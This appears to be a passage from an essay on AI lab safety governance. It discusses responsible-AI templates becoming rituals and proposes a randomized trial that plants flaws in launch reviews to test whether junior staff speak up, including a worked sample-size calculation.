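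The procedure may be most likely to fail by becoming a ritual. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had introduced templates for responsible AI. Staff largely ignored the templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. The study covered only one organisation, but similar behaviour is plausible at other large companies.

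As a partial remedy, Nahar and colleagues used an AI system to write short stories about surprising and serious harm that a team's own product might cause. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary ones. A story about a specific victim might make harm concrete for lab staff, as the patient on the table does for a surgeon, although the effect could fade once people have read a few dozen. Evaluators can also copy last month's paragraph without thinking, so it should help to ask them for a number, such as the chance that a full test would cross the threshold, which someone can later compare with what happened.

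### How to find out whether it works

A lab could test the procedure by planting flaws in its own reviews. Deng and colleagues found hardly any controlled experiments on responsible AI practice in industry, so even a small trial would add a lot to the evidence.

The lab would randomly assign each review to the new procedure or its usual one. An outside organisation would plant one flaw in the papers for most reviews and leave the other papers unaltered to measure false alarms. Some flaws would be obvious, such as a required run that the team never did. Others would require judgement, such as too few attempts to get a dangerous answer out of the model, which is closer to the dispute over the six-day test. The papers would attribute each flawed decision at random to a colleague, a team lead or an executive. If juniors caught the same flaw less often when it was attributed to an executive, the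 difference would directly measure the effect of rank, which few of the hospital experiments did.

Afterwards the organisation would ask everyone in confidence what they had noticed, to distinguish people who saw a flaw and stayed silent from people who missed it. The main result would be the share of noticed flaws that people raised, broken down by their rank. The second would be how often raising a flaw changed the decision. If juniors raised more flaws but decisions stayed the same, the procedure would have made them less afraid to speak up, but speaking up would still be as futile as before.

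To detect a rise of 20 percentage points, such as from 40% to 60%, the trial would need about 100 juniors in each group who had noticed a flaw. People in the same review influence each other, which makes each of them less informative. With five such juniors in each review and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

That comes to about 140 juniors, or 28 reviews, in each group. Hardly any lab makes 56 major launches a year, so most of the reviews would have to be rehearsals based on past launches, or several labs would have to pool their results.

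Rehearsals are also safer. In a real review, a planted flaw could distort the launch decision or distract people from a real flaw, so the outside organisation would have to reveal the planted one before that decision. Staff should know beforehand that some reviews contain planted flaws, but not which ones. This would probably make both groups more alert than usual, though the comparison between them would still be fair.

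Rehearsals can't reproduce the fear of angering a real chief executive days before a real launch. A lab that got good results from rehearsals could then plant a few flaws in early drafts of real reviews. Anthropic already commits to hiring an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That check covers compliance, not results, but the same outsiders could run the trial with planted flaws.
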